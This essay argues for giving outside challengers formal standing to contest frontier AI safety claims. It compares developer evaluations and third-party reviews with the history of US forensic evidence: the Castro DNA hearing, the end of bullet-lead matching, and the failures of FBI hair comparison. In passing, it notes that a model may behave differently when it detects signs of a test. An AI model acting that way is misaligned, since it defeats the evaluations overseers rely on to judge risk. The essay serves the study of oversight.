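# Giving Adversarial Challengers Standing in AI Safety Evaluation

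## What it means to contest an AI safety evaluation

An AI safety evaluation is an attempt to find out whether an AI model could cause serious harm, and whether the precautions around it are good enough for people to use it. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models do most of this work themselves and publish their conclusions. In 2025, for example, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, though not negligible. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed that argument using drafts and other materials that Anthropic supplied.

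A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, or some use of it, stays within a risk limit. A safety case backs that claim with a structured argument and evidence. At present, the company's commitments mostly determine whether an outsider who thinks the claim is wrong can dispute it formally or only write a blog post, what they may look at, and whether anyone has to reply.

Lawyers use "standing" for the right to bring a case before a court. Here it means a recognised right to contest an evaluation, and it has four parts:

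- notice of the claim, in words definite enough to test
- access to whatever a test of it needs, such as the model, the data and the records of earlier tests
- the means to do the work, which include money, time, computing power and expertise
- a reasoned answer from someone with the power to decide.

A challenger can have some of these without the others. Unlimited funds are little use against a claim like "our safeguards are robust", because no finding would clearly refute it. If nobody is obliged to answer a critic who has full access and a precise claim to test, the critic can publish a strong critique and the company can still release the model the next day.

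An adversarial challenger is a person or body assigned to show that a claim is wrong or unsupported. A cooperative auditor, by contrast, works by agreement with the company and reports whatever the evidence seems to support. A red team employed by the developer attacks the model itself, for instance by trying to extract instructions for a weapon, and the developer decides what to do with the findings. The word "adversarial" causes some confusion because AI developers generally use it for attacks on a model. A challenger to a safety claim might never interact with the model, and could succeed just by showing that the company's test was too easy or its sample too small.

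### How a frontier model is evaluated today

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes two stages of internal work. Company staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company then usually publishes its results, either in a "system card" that accompanies the release or in a longer risk report.

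Outside assessors may also check the developer's work, test the model by different methods, or lend expertise the company lacks. In the Forum's account, the developer chooses when to bring them in and how deep they go. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged external tests in areas including long autonomous work, deception and offensive hacking. But until recently, outsiders often received only the final version shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, itself an evaluator, argues that this is too late to catch problems that arise during development or while the company is using the model internally. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations whose staff would work on its premises.

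*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessment relies on public information and products. When developers grant more access, they typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

METR's practice shows roughly what an auditor gains and gives up under such terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text that the models produce before answering. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. In exchange, each participant approved which non-public information METR could disclose. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation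 for these assessments, although companies have provided access and free model usage. METR has also tested some released models, such as DeepSeek-R1, without the developer's involvement.

A reviewer can get a developer to change a claim through cooperation. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published an original review and then an updated one covering revisions it expected Anthropic to make. METR had notice, access and something close to an answer, but it had them because Anthropic was willing to provide them. If the final wording was inadequate, METR's stated recourse was to publish another review.

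### How expert evidence enters a US trial

Criminal courts have a much longer record of letting one side attack the other side's technical claims. Suppose a prosecutor wants an examiner to tell the jury that a bullet came from the defendant's gun. The defence learns of this through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. In federal criminal cases, the defence can request the test results and a statement of the examiner's opinions and the reasons for them. Defence lawyers can then ask the judge to exclude the testimony. If the judge lets it in, they can cross-examine the examiner in front of the jury and call an expert of their own if they can get one.

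The rules for excluding an expert go back to 1923. In *Frye v. United States*, an appeals court in Washington rejected evidence from an early lie detector, which measured blood pressure, because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by PCAST, President Obama's council of science advisers, notes that the judges looked for acceptance among physiologists and psychologists rather than among lie-detector experts, a detail that matters for anyone borrowing this test.

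In 1993 the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* replaced *Frye* in the federal courts and made the trial judge a "gatekeeper" who must decide whether an expert's method is scientifically valid. The Court suggested five factors: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. Judges may weigh these flexibly, and no single factor is decisive. By 2016 more than half the states had rules that followed the federal ones, while the rest kept *Frye* or a variant of it.

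*Daubert* interpreted Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and an amendment in 2000 added its requirements to the rule, so that expert testimony must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Many judges still admitted testimony based on thin data or a misapplied method, and left the jury to weigh those flaws. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), is meant to prevent this. The side offering the expert must now show the judge that the testimony "more likely than not" meets every requirement, and the opinion itself must reflect a reliable application of the method.

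*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the drafting committee's reporter, describes how that change came about. The committee rejected a separate rule that would have required empirical proof of accuracy for forensic methods. It also rejected a ban on experts overstating their conclusions, even though the reporter had submitted a digest finding such overstatement by forensic experts in about 25 percent of reported federal criminal cases. The main opponent of the ban was the Department of Justice, whose own experts it would have restrained. On error rates, only a sentence in a note to the rule remains, advising judges to obtain an estimate "where possible", so a forensic examiner can still testify in federal court without one.

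### False positives, false negatives and error rates

Measuring an error rate requires cases whose true answers are already known. Forensic writers call a study that uses such cases a black-box study, though "known-answer study" is a plainer name. Suppose the organisers of one give examiners 1,000 pairs of fingerprints. Both prints come from the same finger in half the pairs and from different fingers in the rest. The numbers in this example are invented.

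| True origin of the pair | Examiner reports a match | Examiner reports no match |
|---|---|---|
| Same finger (500 pairs) | 450 true positives | 50 false negatives |
| Different fingers (500 pairs) | 10 false positives | 490 true negatives |

The false positive rate is 10 out of 500, or 2 percent. The false negative rate is 50 out of 500, or 10 percent, so the method's sensitivity (the share of true matches that it finds) is 90 percent. An overall "error rate" of 6 percent would be arithmetically correct but would hide the false positive rate, which a defendant cares about most.

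Even the 2 percent false positive rate isn't enough for a jury to judge how likely a reported match is to be right, because that also depends on how plausible the match was beforehand. PCAST's calculation starts by dividing the sensitivity by the false positive rate, which here gives 90/2 = 45. If a common source and different sources were equally likely at the start, the probability that the match is right is 45/(45 + 1), or about 98 percent. If different sources were 100 times more likely, as might happen when police trawl a database, the probability is 45/(45 + 100), or about 31 percent.

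Small studies can miss a substantial error rate. An examiner who makes no false positives in 100 attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 3 percent, using the conventional 95 percent confidence bound. With 25 attempts, the bound is roughly 1 in 9. "Inconclusive" answers can also make a method look more accurate than it is. PCAST imagines 1,000 tests that produce 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct answers. The false positive rate is 1 percent when counted over all the tests, even though every definite answer was wrong.

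In an AI safety evaluation, a positive result is usually a finding of danger, so a false positive holds back a harmless model and a false negative clears a dangerous one. When a company announces that its tests found nothing alarming, the value of that news depends heavily on the tests' false negative rate.

### The 2009 and 2016 reports on forensic science

Decades of courtroom challenge did not lead forensic examiners to measure these rates routinely. After Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the field, the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only method rigorously shown to be able to consistently tie evidence to a specific person or source with high certainty. For many other methods, it found few published studies of whether they worked at all.

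The committee found that in reported criminal cases, trial judges rarely excluded or limited prosecution experts, and appeals courts routinely rejected defendants' complaints about this. It acknowledged that reported opinions are an incomplete sample. It judged that the adversarial process "is not suited to the task of finding 'scientific truth'" because judges and lawyers generally lack the necessary scientific training, trial judges decide alone and often with little time for research, and appeals courts defer heavily to those decisions.

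This is probably the best-credentialed objection to giving AI challengers standing, but most of the committee's reasons concern who decides and what help they have. The committee also noticed that in civil cases, both sides seemed more likely to have experts, and appeals courts seemed more willing to second-guess the trial judge. The parties' resources may therefore matter a good deal, although civil and criminal cases differ in plenty of other ways. A harder problem would remain even with expert judges and well-funded defendants, because cross-examination can reveal that nobody has measured a method's error rate, but someone still has to measure it.

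In 2016, PCAST distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner could use it reliably and did so in the case at hand. DNA analysis of a sample from one person shows why both matter. The chance that two people share a profile is tiny, but the chance that a laboratory mixes up its samples is much higher. PCAST also held that experience, certification and professional consensus cannot substitute for measured accuracy.

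The distinction carries over to AI quite well. A quiz on pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology but be a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon, a worry the Frontier Model Forum itself raises. That is a foundational flaw, and an outsider could often spot it from a good description of the test. If staff ran a sound test with a faulty scoring script, the flaw is in the application, and finding it requires logs and probably a rerun.

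The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represented 2,500 district attorneys, wrote to Obama to object to the report's logic. PCAST (2017) addressed the responses it had received in an addendum. The rules committee's reporter observed that most courts had "generally not budged from precedent" after either report.

### Where the comparison with AI is strained

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) describes forensic work as mostly seeking evidence of responsibility for past actions. The question of whether a defendant fired a gun, for example, already has an answer. AI evaluators, by contrast, try to predict how a system will behave with millions of users, in situations nobody has tried, while the developer keeps changing it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

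Error rates are much harder to get for AI safety tests than for forensic methods. Researchers can fire a gun and know which gun marked the cartridge, but nobody has a stock of models known to cause catastrophes on which to try out a safety test. DNA testing also exposed old forensic mistakes by providing an independent check, and by 2016 it had cleared 342 convicted people. A forecast that catastrophe is very unlikely gets no such check, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the annual risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Examining a fingerprint also doesn't change it, whereas a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

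A safety case also contains many statements about the past, so the comparison with a trial is less strained than it first looks. A challenger with the records could dispute whether the safeguards blocked the attacks in a particular test, or whether monitoring covered all internal use last month, much as a defence expert disputes a laboratory report.

The parties in a criminal trial are hard to match to those in an AI safety evaluation. The obvious challenger in a trial is the defendant, who has a lawyer and a strong reason to fight, and the court resolves reasonable doubt in the defendant's favour. The people who would suffer from a wrong safety claim are mostly members of the public who have never heard of the evaluation. Somebody would have to choose who argues for them and decide whether doubt about a model should delay its release.

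## How challengers changed DNA profiling and ended bullet-lead matching

In 2009, DNA analysis was the only forensic method that the National Research Council considered rigorously proven. It had looked much less secure twenty years earlier, and it improved partly because defence lawyers and academic scientists challenged it in court. Similar challenges helped end the FBI's practice of matching bullets by the chemistry of their lead.

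### The blood on Castro's watch

In February 1987 someone stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in their Bronx apartment. Police suspected Joseph Castro, a local handyman, and took his watch, which had a small stain that looked like blood. Castro said the blood was his own. Lifecodes, a company that sold DNA tests, compared the stain with Ponce's blood and reported a match. According to *DNA as Evidence* (1990), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the company estimated that about 1 in 100 million Hispanic people would have the same DNA pattern.

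DNA evidence entered American criminal courts in 1986, and Thompson (1993), in *Evaluating the Admissibility of New Genetic Identification Tests*, writes that it met almost no opposition at first. In a Virginia murder case, a Lifecodes witness put the chance of a coincidental match at 1 in 705 million. The defence found no expert to dispute the evidence, and the defendant was soon on death row. A Maryland appeals court upheld DNA evidence in 1989 "since there was no evidence to the contrary". Some judges thought the test was fail-safe, believing that a technician's mistake would leave the film blank.

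The test compared stretches of DNA whose lengths vary a lot between people. A technician cut the DNA with an enzyme, put the fragments in a gel and applied an electric field, which moved short fragments further than long ones. Radioactive probes then attached to the fragments of interest, which showed up as dark bands on X-ray film. If the bands from two samples lined up, the samples might have come from the same person. To judge how strong that evidence was, the laboratory had to estimate how common the pattern was.

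### What the defence found in the films

Two defence lawyers, Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld, took on the hearing about whether this evidence could go to a jury. Scheck later told the Academy of Achievement that they distrusted Lifecodes because it had not published peer-reviewed articles or done basic validation research. This criticism seems a little unfair, since the judge's opinion lists several papers by Lifecodes staff, including one on dried bloodstains.

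The lawyers found scientific help at a 1988 meeting on forensic DNA that Lifecodes had partly funded. Banbury Center's *DNA Technology and Forensic Science* (2017) describes how they discussed the Castro data there with Eric Lander, a geneticist and mathematician, and Richard Roberts, a molecular biologist who was an expert witness for the prosecution.

The hearing in *People v. Castro* (1989) lasted 12 weeks and produced about 5,000 pages of transcript. Lifecodes' films still existed, so the defence's experts could read them instead of relying on the company's conclusions. The judge, Gerald Sheindlin, called the result "a piercing attack upon each molecule of evidence".

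The worst problem was at one of the three DNA locations that Lifecodes had tested. Ponce's blood showed three bands there, and the blood on the watch showed five. Lifecodes attributed the two extra bands to contamination, probably from bacteria, but its own probes for bacterial DNA had shown nothing at those positions. If the extra bands were human, the blood on the watch wasn't Ponce's. Technicians could have repeated the test to see whether the bands came back, or exposed the film for longer, but they had done neither, and by the time of the hearing it was too late.

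At another location, each sample had a single band. This looked like a match, but bacteria had degraded the DNA on the watch, so a second, longer fragment might have disappeared. A control probe for a long fragment that everybody has would have helped settle this, but Lifecodes hadn't used one. It had also tried to determine the sex of the person whose blood was on the watch without running the standard male and female controls.

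Lifecodes' staff had judged by eye whether two bands matched, although the company's report implied that they used an objective rule, under which bands matched if their measured lengths differed by less than three standard deviations. Lander described this in a 1989 article in *Nature*, quoted at length in *Pitchfork*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides on forensic genetics. Lifecodes' forensic director conceded that the report's wording "may not be the best explanation" of what the company did.

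Lifecodes also used one standard to match the samples and another to count how often each band occurred in its database, a difference that can greatly change the result. In an invented example, a laboratory treats two bands as the same if they are within three units of each other, but counts only database bands within one unit. Each band then looks about a third as common as it should, and multiplying four such frequencies together gives a final figure about 81 times too small.

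Multiplying frequencies is also valid only if the bands are independent. Lander found that 17 percent of people in Lifecodes' Hispanic database had a single band at one location, and 13 percent had a single band at another. Random mating would produce about 4 percent at each. He took this as a sign that the "Hispanic" population contained distinct subgroups. A pattern that was rare among Hispanic people as a whole might then be fairly common in the community where the murder happened.

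Sheindlin never had to choose another figure for Castro, although he wrote that he would have excluded or substantially reduced Lifecodes' number. A Georgia case from the following year, *Caldwell v. State*, gives some idea of how large a reduction could be. The court rejected Lifecodes' estimate of 1 in 24 million because the company's database didn't fit the assumption of random mating, and required a figure of 1 in 250,000, calculated from the same database. The lower figure would still be strong evidence against most suspects, but Lifecodes had overstated the rarity of the match roughly a hundredfold.

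### The experts meet without the lawyers

After they had testified, four of the expert witnesses, from both sides, met on their own to review the evidence. They wrote in a two-page statement that both the scientific evidence and the legal procedures for assessing it were inadequate. The judge didn't accept the statement as evidence, so the defence recalled two of the prosecution's experts, Roberts and the molecular biologist Carl Dobkin, who testified that the results at the disputed location were inconclusive. By the end, the prosecution agreed that the jury shouldn't hear about a match.

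The experts probably wouldn't have agreed without the earlier fight, because Roberts had testified for the prosecution before he changed his assessment of the tests. But they agreed once they could look at the films together and discuss them as they would any other data, and cross-examination doesn't seem to have produced the agreement.

In August 1989, Sheindlin ruled that forensic DNA testing was generally accepted and could be reliable. Lander and another defence expert had told him it would be ready in about six months, but neither could name a new technique that would arrive in that time, so he reasoned that it must be ready already. He found that the fault lay in what Lifecodes had done with these samples. He therefore barred the claim that the blood was Ponce's, but allowed the finding that it wasn't Castro's, which didn't depend on population statistics.

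Sheindlin also proposed that in future cases, whoever offered DNA evidence should hand over the films, laboratory notebooks, quality-control results, matching rule and population database, along with a written account of any contamination or error. This is a much more specific right of access than "cooperate with reasonable requests", and it would let a rival expert redo most of the analysis. But under the proposed rules, once the side offering the evidence had made an initial showing that the tests were sound, the challenger would have the burden of proving that they weren't.

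Castro pleaded guilty later that year, so no jury heard the case. The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin, whom the Washington slides quote, sees no reason to doubt that he committed the murders. The defence had shown only that Lifecodes' evidence didn't support a conclusion that was probably true. An AI company could similarly have a safe model but a bad argument for its safety.

Few other defendants had a 12-week hearing and an expert like Eric Lander. *Beyond People v. Castro* (Dougherty, 1991) cites Lifecodes' own count that courts had admitted its test in 95 criminal cases by January 1990 and had rejected its match only in Castro's. The laboratory work was presumably better in some of those cases. But *DNA as Evidence* noted that many defendants couldn't afford to rebut a DNA test, and nobody knows how many of the other matches would have survived the same scrutiny.

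### How the DNA dispute ended

The arguments in *Castro* were mostly about how often two people would match by coincidence. A Minnesota case three months later, *State v. Schwartz*, drew attention to how often laboratories made mistakes. California's crime laboratory directors had sent samples of known origin to Cellmark, Lifecodes' main competitor, and Cellmark declared one false match in 44 samples. Even if the true error rate was a thousand times lower than 1 in 44, a jury could learn almost nothing about the chance of a mistake from a coincidence figure of 1 in 100 million. The Minnesota Supreme Court excluded Cellmark's results and ruled that the other side must be able to review the underlying data.

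Lander had called for the National Academy of Sciences to set guidelines. He reported that the Academy had planned a study for 1988 but postponed it indefinitely when the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, declined to fund it. An official told him the study was unwelcome because scientists had done their part by discovering DNA. The National Research Council, which carries out the Academy's studies, convened a panel in 1990. The front matter of the National Academy of Sciences (1992) report lists Lander as a member.

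By then the dispute was so bitter that the head of the FBI's laboratory called it a war. According to Thompson, supporters of the tests believed that a few scientists were collecting large fees for exaggerated criticism. Whether hired experts can be trusted is a fair question, discussed below. Critics thought that the laboratories lacked rigour and were attacking those who said so. Thompson lists ten appeals court decisions from 1989 to 1993 that held DNA evidence inadmissible.

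In a 1992 report, a National Academies panel endorsed forensic DNA testing but recommended changes that conflicted with what most laboratories were doing. The panel also said that announcing a match was "meaningless" without a scientifically valid estimate, or at least an upper limit, of how often such matches occur by chance.

For that estimate it proposed a "ceiling principle", which deliberately overstated how common each band was. If a laboratory never assigns a band a frequency below 10 percent, a pair of different bands at one location has a frequency of at least 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 50. Four locations give at least 1 in 50⁴, or 1 in 6.25 million. The principle was meant to end the argument by giving the defendant every benefit of the doubt while still producing very persuasive numbers.

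It didn't quite work, because a number of geneticists attacked the principle as scientifically flawed, and some courts continued to exclude DNA evidence. In 1994 Lander and Bruce Budowle, who had designed much of the FBI's DNA programme, announced in *Nature* that the DNA wars were over. They cited more than 400 scientific papers, 150 court decisions and three sets of technical guidelines for laboratories, according to BioWorld (1994). Others thought this was premature. In *How convincing is DNA evidence?*, published the same year, Balding and Donnelly agreed that some of the controversy was over but argued that courts had been misled about the strength of the evidence.

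A second National Research Council report, in 1996, replaced the ceiling principle with a direct correction for subgroups. If a fraction *p* of the DNA copies in a population have a certain length, then under random mating, a fraction *p*² of people will have two copies of that length. Subgroups raise this to *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)θ, where θ (theta) measures how divided the population is. The committee noted that θ was higher among American Indians than among white, black or Hispanic Americans. It recommended setting θ to 0.01 for most of the US population and 0.03 for small, isolated groups.

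These values suggest that Lander was partly wrong about the Hispanic database. With θ at 0.03, the share of people with a single band should rise from 4 percent to about 7 percent, but he had found 13 and 17 percent. Subgroups alone would produce 17 percent only if θ were about 0.14, which is implausibly high. Measurement problems probably explain most of the remaining excess, since two fragments of nearly equal length can blur into one band. Lander had complained that many fragments lay very close together on the gel. He was right that the data didn't fit Lifecodes' assumptions, but other scientists took several years to work out why, and a judge could hardly have done it during the hearing.

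The basic laboratory technique was never really in dispute. In *People v. Golub*, a Long Island murder case tried in 1990, the defence's own expert agreed that Lifecodes' procedure closely followed standard methods in molecular biology. The trial did give some reason to doubt that such questions should be left to juries. Dougherty quotes a newspaper report that several jurors had their eyes closed during the DNA testimony.

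### Why matching bullet lead didn't show much

FBI examiners used bullet-lead analysis when police had no gun to test or the bullet was too damaged to show a gun's marks. Weinman (2007), in *Say Goodbye to Lead Bullet Analysis*, quotes a description of the method, which dates from the 1960s. Examiners measured seven trace elements in the lead, including arsenic and antimony. If a bullet from the crime scene had nearly the same composition as cartridges from a suspect's home, an examiner might testify that they came from the same source, or even the same box.

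Bullet-lead matching assumed that each batch of molten lead had its own composition, and that manufacturers packed bullets from the same batch together. Both assumptions are weak. Refiners repeatedly aim for the same specifications, so bullets from unrelated batches can be chemically indistinguishable. The 2004 National Research Council committee also estimated that a single uniform batch could yield from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets. Because factories mix their stock, one box can contain lead from several batches, and bullets from one batch end up in many boxes.

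Even a perfectly measured bullet-lead match might mean only that two people had bought the same popular ammunition. If a tenth of the cartridges on sale in a town came from one batch, an innocent owner would have about a 1 in 10 chance of matching. The real fraction might have been far higher or lower, but the FBI had no data on how batches were distributed among shops and towns. Lifecodes' population database was flawed, but bullet-lead examiners had no equivalent.

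Examiners could declare matches by a method called chaining. If bullet A was close to bullet B, and B was close to C, they could put all three in one group even though A and C were clearly different. The more bullets they tested, the easier it became to link two that didn't match directly.

William Tobin, a senior metallurgist at the FBI, took up the question after he retired. In 2002 he published a review with Erik Randich, another metallurgist, and two colleagues from the lead industry. They used refiners' records, which showed which batch each sample had come from. They found that the composition could change within a single batch, and that different batches, sometimes made years apart, could be indistinguishable in composition.

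Gallagher (2005), in *Shooting Holes in Bullet Analysis*, traces the downfall of bullet-lead matching partly to Jacqueline Behn, who had been trying to clear her brother Michael of a New Jersey murder. In early 2005 a state appeals court rejected the bullet-lead evidence and reversed his conviction.

### The FBI stops, and defendants wait

By that time a National Research Council committee had already reported, at the FBI's request. The FBI emphasised that it had no say in choosing the 13 members, who included chemists, metallurgists, statisticians and lawyers, and that it attended only the public sessions. In the National Academies' *Forensic Analysis* (2004), the committee found the chemistry sound but criticised other parts of the laboratory's practice. It concluded that the available data couldn't support testimony that a bullet came from a particular box, and that such testimony could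 be seriously misleading.

The FBI stopped testing when the report came out in February 2004. Post (2005), in *FBI bullet test misses target*, reported that the bureau disclosed the suspension only in late March 2005, shortly after the New Jersey reversal. In the meantime, the bureau had revised its procedures along the lines the committee recommended, apparently intending to resume testing. On September 1, 2005, it announced that it was abandoning the method permanently.

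By the FBI's count, its laboratory had analysed bullet lead in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s, and its examiners had testified in fewer than a fifth of them. Juries may therefore have heard the evidence in up to several hundred trials. That figure excludes cases in which defendants pleaded guilty after learning of a match.

The FBI notified about 300 agencies that had received positive match reports. *FBI Drops Controversial Bullet Tests* (Sniffen, 2005) dates the earliest of these reports to 1966, while a newspaper story reproduced in Nemann Law Offices' *FBI abandons controversial bullet matching technique* gives 1996, which is more likely given how few agencies were involved. The notices went to law enforcement agencies, prosecutors and courts, so a prisoner would hear about them only if a recipient passed on the news. The FBI said it had not determined that any of the results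 were wrong.

In November 2007, more than three and a half years after the committee's report, the FBI (2007) acknowledged concerns that its messages had not been clear enough or had not reached the right people. It promised a new round of outreach and case reviews. The announcement followed an investigation by *The Washington Post* and CBS News.

### What made the challenges effective

In both disputes the challengers had raw data they could analyse themselves. In *Castro* it came from Lifecodes' own films and records. Tobin and his colleagues got theirs from lead refiners, so they didn't need the FBI's permission. Outsiders who want to test an AI company's claims can sometimes get data independently too, for instance by running their own experiments on a released model, but they can get the company's internal monitoring logs only from the company.

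They also had at least as much expertise as the people they were criticising. An ordinary defence lawyer could have asked a Lifecodes witness whether the test was reliable, and the witness would have said yes. It took someone with Lander's expertise to notice that Lifecodes used one rule for declaring a match and another for its database. Tobin also knew the FBI's laboratory from working there.

Neither group could settle the question for everybody else. Sheindlin's ruling applied to one defendant, and other New York judges were free to disagree with it. The National Research Council could address the method itself, and both sides had some reason to take its findings seriously. Its members didn't need to win a particular case, although the council wasn't perfectly neutral. Critics accused the 1992 panel of bias, and in 2004 the FBI had chosen the questions.

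None of this forced anyone to state an error rate before testifying. A test organised by crime laboratory directors revealed Cellmark's false match, and the FBI never had a comparable error rate for bullet-lead matching.

### Whether scientific review would have come anyway

The courtroom fights arguably mattered less than they seem to. According to the organisers of the Banbury meeting, by 1989 forensic scientists probably had more committees looking into DNA than into every other issue combined. Geneticists were using similar techniques every day and would presumably have noticed bad statistics sooner or later. The FBI commissioned a statistical study of bullet lead in 2000 and set up internal review teams in 2001, before Tobin and his colleagues published their paper.

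For DNA, the shelved Academy study is good evidence that the challenge made a difference. Scientists had proposed a review before *Castro*, but it stalled because the Justice Department's research arm wouldn't fund it. It went ahead after *Castro* and several other embarrassing cases. Some review would probably have happened eventually, given how important the technology was, but the challenge seems to have brought it forward and directed attention to what laboratories actually did with difficult samples.

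The bullet-lead case is less clear. The FBI deserves some credit for requesting the review that undermined its method. But examiners had used the technique for decades without such a review, and the bureau described the study as part of an effort to answer "questions surrounding" the analysis, some of which surely came from defence experts. Gallagher gives the Behn case much of the credit, but he was writing for a local newspaper, which had an obvious reason to favour the New Jersey part of the story. The order of events suggests that the committee's report stopped the testing and that continued pressure from courts and critics made it harder to restart. The review did much less for people whom the evidence had already helped to convict, and the FBI tried again to reach them only because of reporters.

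## Why hair and bite-mark comparison survived in court for decades

Hair and bite-mark comparison were used in the same courts as DNA profiling and bullet-lead matching, and fared much better than they deserved. Hair comparison was an established method by the 1950s, and the FBI's laboratory declared matches by microscope alone until 1996. Throughout that time, defendants had a right to cross-examine the examiner and a strong incentive to contest the evidence. Anyone who wants to rely on adversarial challengers has to explain why these defendants achieved so little.

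### What hair examiners compared

In July 1978 a man in a stocking mask shot and killed a Washington taxi driver outside his home. Police found a stocking a block away, and an FBI examiner, James Hilverda, testified that a hair in it matched Santae Tribble's "in all microscopic characteristics". Tribble, who was 17 when the driver was killed, had three witnesses to support his alibi. The jurors asked about the stocking during their deliberations and convicted him 40 minutes later, according to a 2012 *Washington Post* investigation reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

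Hairs from one head vary a good deal, so a careful examiner collected perhaps 100 from the suspect and picked about 20 to represent the range. The examiner then compared them with the crime-scene hair under a microscope, looking at features such as colour, pigment and the thickness of each layer. If the crime-scene hair fell within the suspect's range, it could have been his. But examiners did not agree on how many features had to match. Some used six or seven, and others wanted 20 or 30. Hilverda told the jury that he relied on about 15, but his notes recorded only that the hair was black and came from a human head, and that the person was African American.

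As with DNA, the strength of a match depended on how many other people would match too. Laboratories had good figures for blood groups, such as the roughly 40 percent of white Americans who have type A. Nobody had collected such figures for hair, or worked out which features tend to occur together. Examiners could also disagree about what they saw. A reported match might therefore have fit one person in ten or one in ten thousand. In 1985 an international symposium on hair comparison adopted the rule that examiners should say no more than that a hair was "consistent" with the defendant's or "could have" come from him.

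Some examiners made up the missing numbers. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, describe how Arnold Melnikoff, who ran Montana's crime laboratory, told a jury that a head hair and a pubic hair each had a 1 in 100 chance of matching a particular person. He multiplied the two to get 1 in 10,000. He had no data for either figure, and even with data the multiplication would have been wrong, because people with dark hair on their heads are more likely to have dark pubic hair.

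Hilverda appealed to his experience, saying he had seen two people's hairs share the same characteristics "only on very rare occasions". An examiner who wrongly matched a hair would usually never find out, so thousands of past cases were little evidence of his accuracy. The prosecutor in Tribble's trial went further and suggested there was perhaps one chance in 10 million that the hair was someone else's.

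*Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs* (Houck and Budowle, 2002) compared the two methods on hairs submitted to the FBI between 1996 and 2000. Of 80 hairs that examiners had associated with a person under the microscope, DNA testing ruled out that person for nine, or about 11 percent. The true share of wrong associations could be a little higher, since mitochondrial DNA passes down the maternal line and many people can share it. This is a share of the reported matches, not a false positive rate. Houck and Budowle took the result as evidence that microscopy was useful, which seems fair for screening hairs before a DNA test, but the method is far too inaccurate to support "one in 10 million".

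### How the FBI came to review its own testimony

The first official inquiry into the FBI's laboratory began because Frederic Whitehurst, a chemist who worked there, complained in 1994 about unreliable procedures and untrustworthy testimony, mostly in explosives cases. The Justice Department set up a task force, which had scientists re-examine the work of 13 examiners. The task force sent the scientists' reports to prosecutors and let them decide whether to tell defendants.

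The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *An Assessment of the 1996 Department of Justice Task Force Review* (2014) could confirm that prosecutors had disclosed these reports to only 15 of 402 defendants. The task force didn't track disclosures, so other defendants may have received them. Texas executed Benjamin Boyle in 1997, before the task force reached his case, and a scientist later found the FBI's analysis in that case unsupportable. Prosecutors in Washington received a report that discredited the hair evidence against Donald Gates and never passed it on. He stayed in prison for roughly another six years, until DNA cleared him of rape and murder in 2009.

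Gates's lawyers, at the District of Columbia's Public Defender Service, then asked the local court to widen the inquiry to every conviction in the District involving FBI hair and fibre examiners, and to give the Service access to the files. Chief Judge Satterfield (2011) declined to order either, but urged prosecutors to consider whether other examiners' testimony should be reviewed. The public defenders had more success with individual cases, obtaining DNA tests for Tribble and for Kirk Odom, whom a jury had convicted of a 1981 rape. The tests showed that the hair in Odom's case wasn't his, and that none of the 13 hairs in the stocking, one of which came from a dog, were Tribble's.

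Three different examiners had testified against Gates, Tribble and Odom, so the FBI could no longer blame the problem on one bad employee. In 2013 the bureau and the Justice Department agreed to review old hair cases with the Innocence Project, which uses DNA to overturn wrongful convictions, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). NACDL (2013) credits the three exonerations with motivating the FBI.

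The four organisations first agreed on what an examiner could legitimately say. They then looked for cases, mostly from before 2000, in which the FBI had linked a hair to a known person, and tried to obtain the trial transcripts. The FBI and the two defence organisations independently checked each transcript for errors. NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* describes a procedure for resolving disagreements. According to Wisconsin Watch (2017), the examiners' errors included implying that a hair could have come only from the defendant and giving odds without supporting data.

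The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) reports that the FBI had reviewed about 500 of nearly 3,000 cases by March 2015. Prosecutors had used examiners' testimony against the defendant in 268 trials, and 257 of those trials (96 percent) contained erroneous statements. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such errors in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and nine of them had already been executed. The reviewers found errors in 33 of these 35 cases.

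The 96 percent figure counts trials in which an examiner overstated the evidence, and many of those defendants may well have been guilty. Even so, almost every FBI hair examiner overstepped the field's own rules in front of judges and defence lawyers, apparently for decades. The FBI had also trained several hundred state and local examiners, whose cases the review didn't cover.

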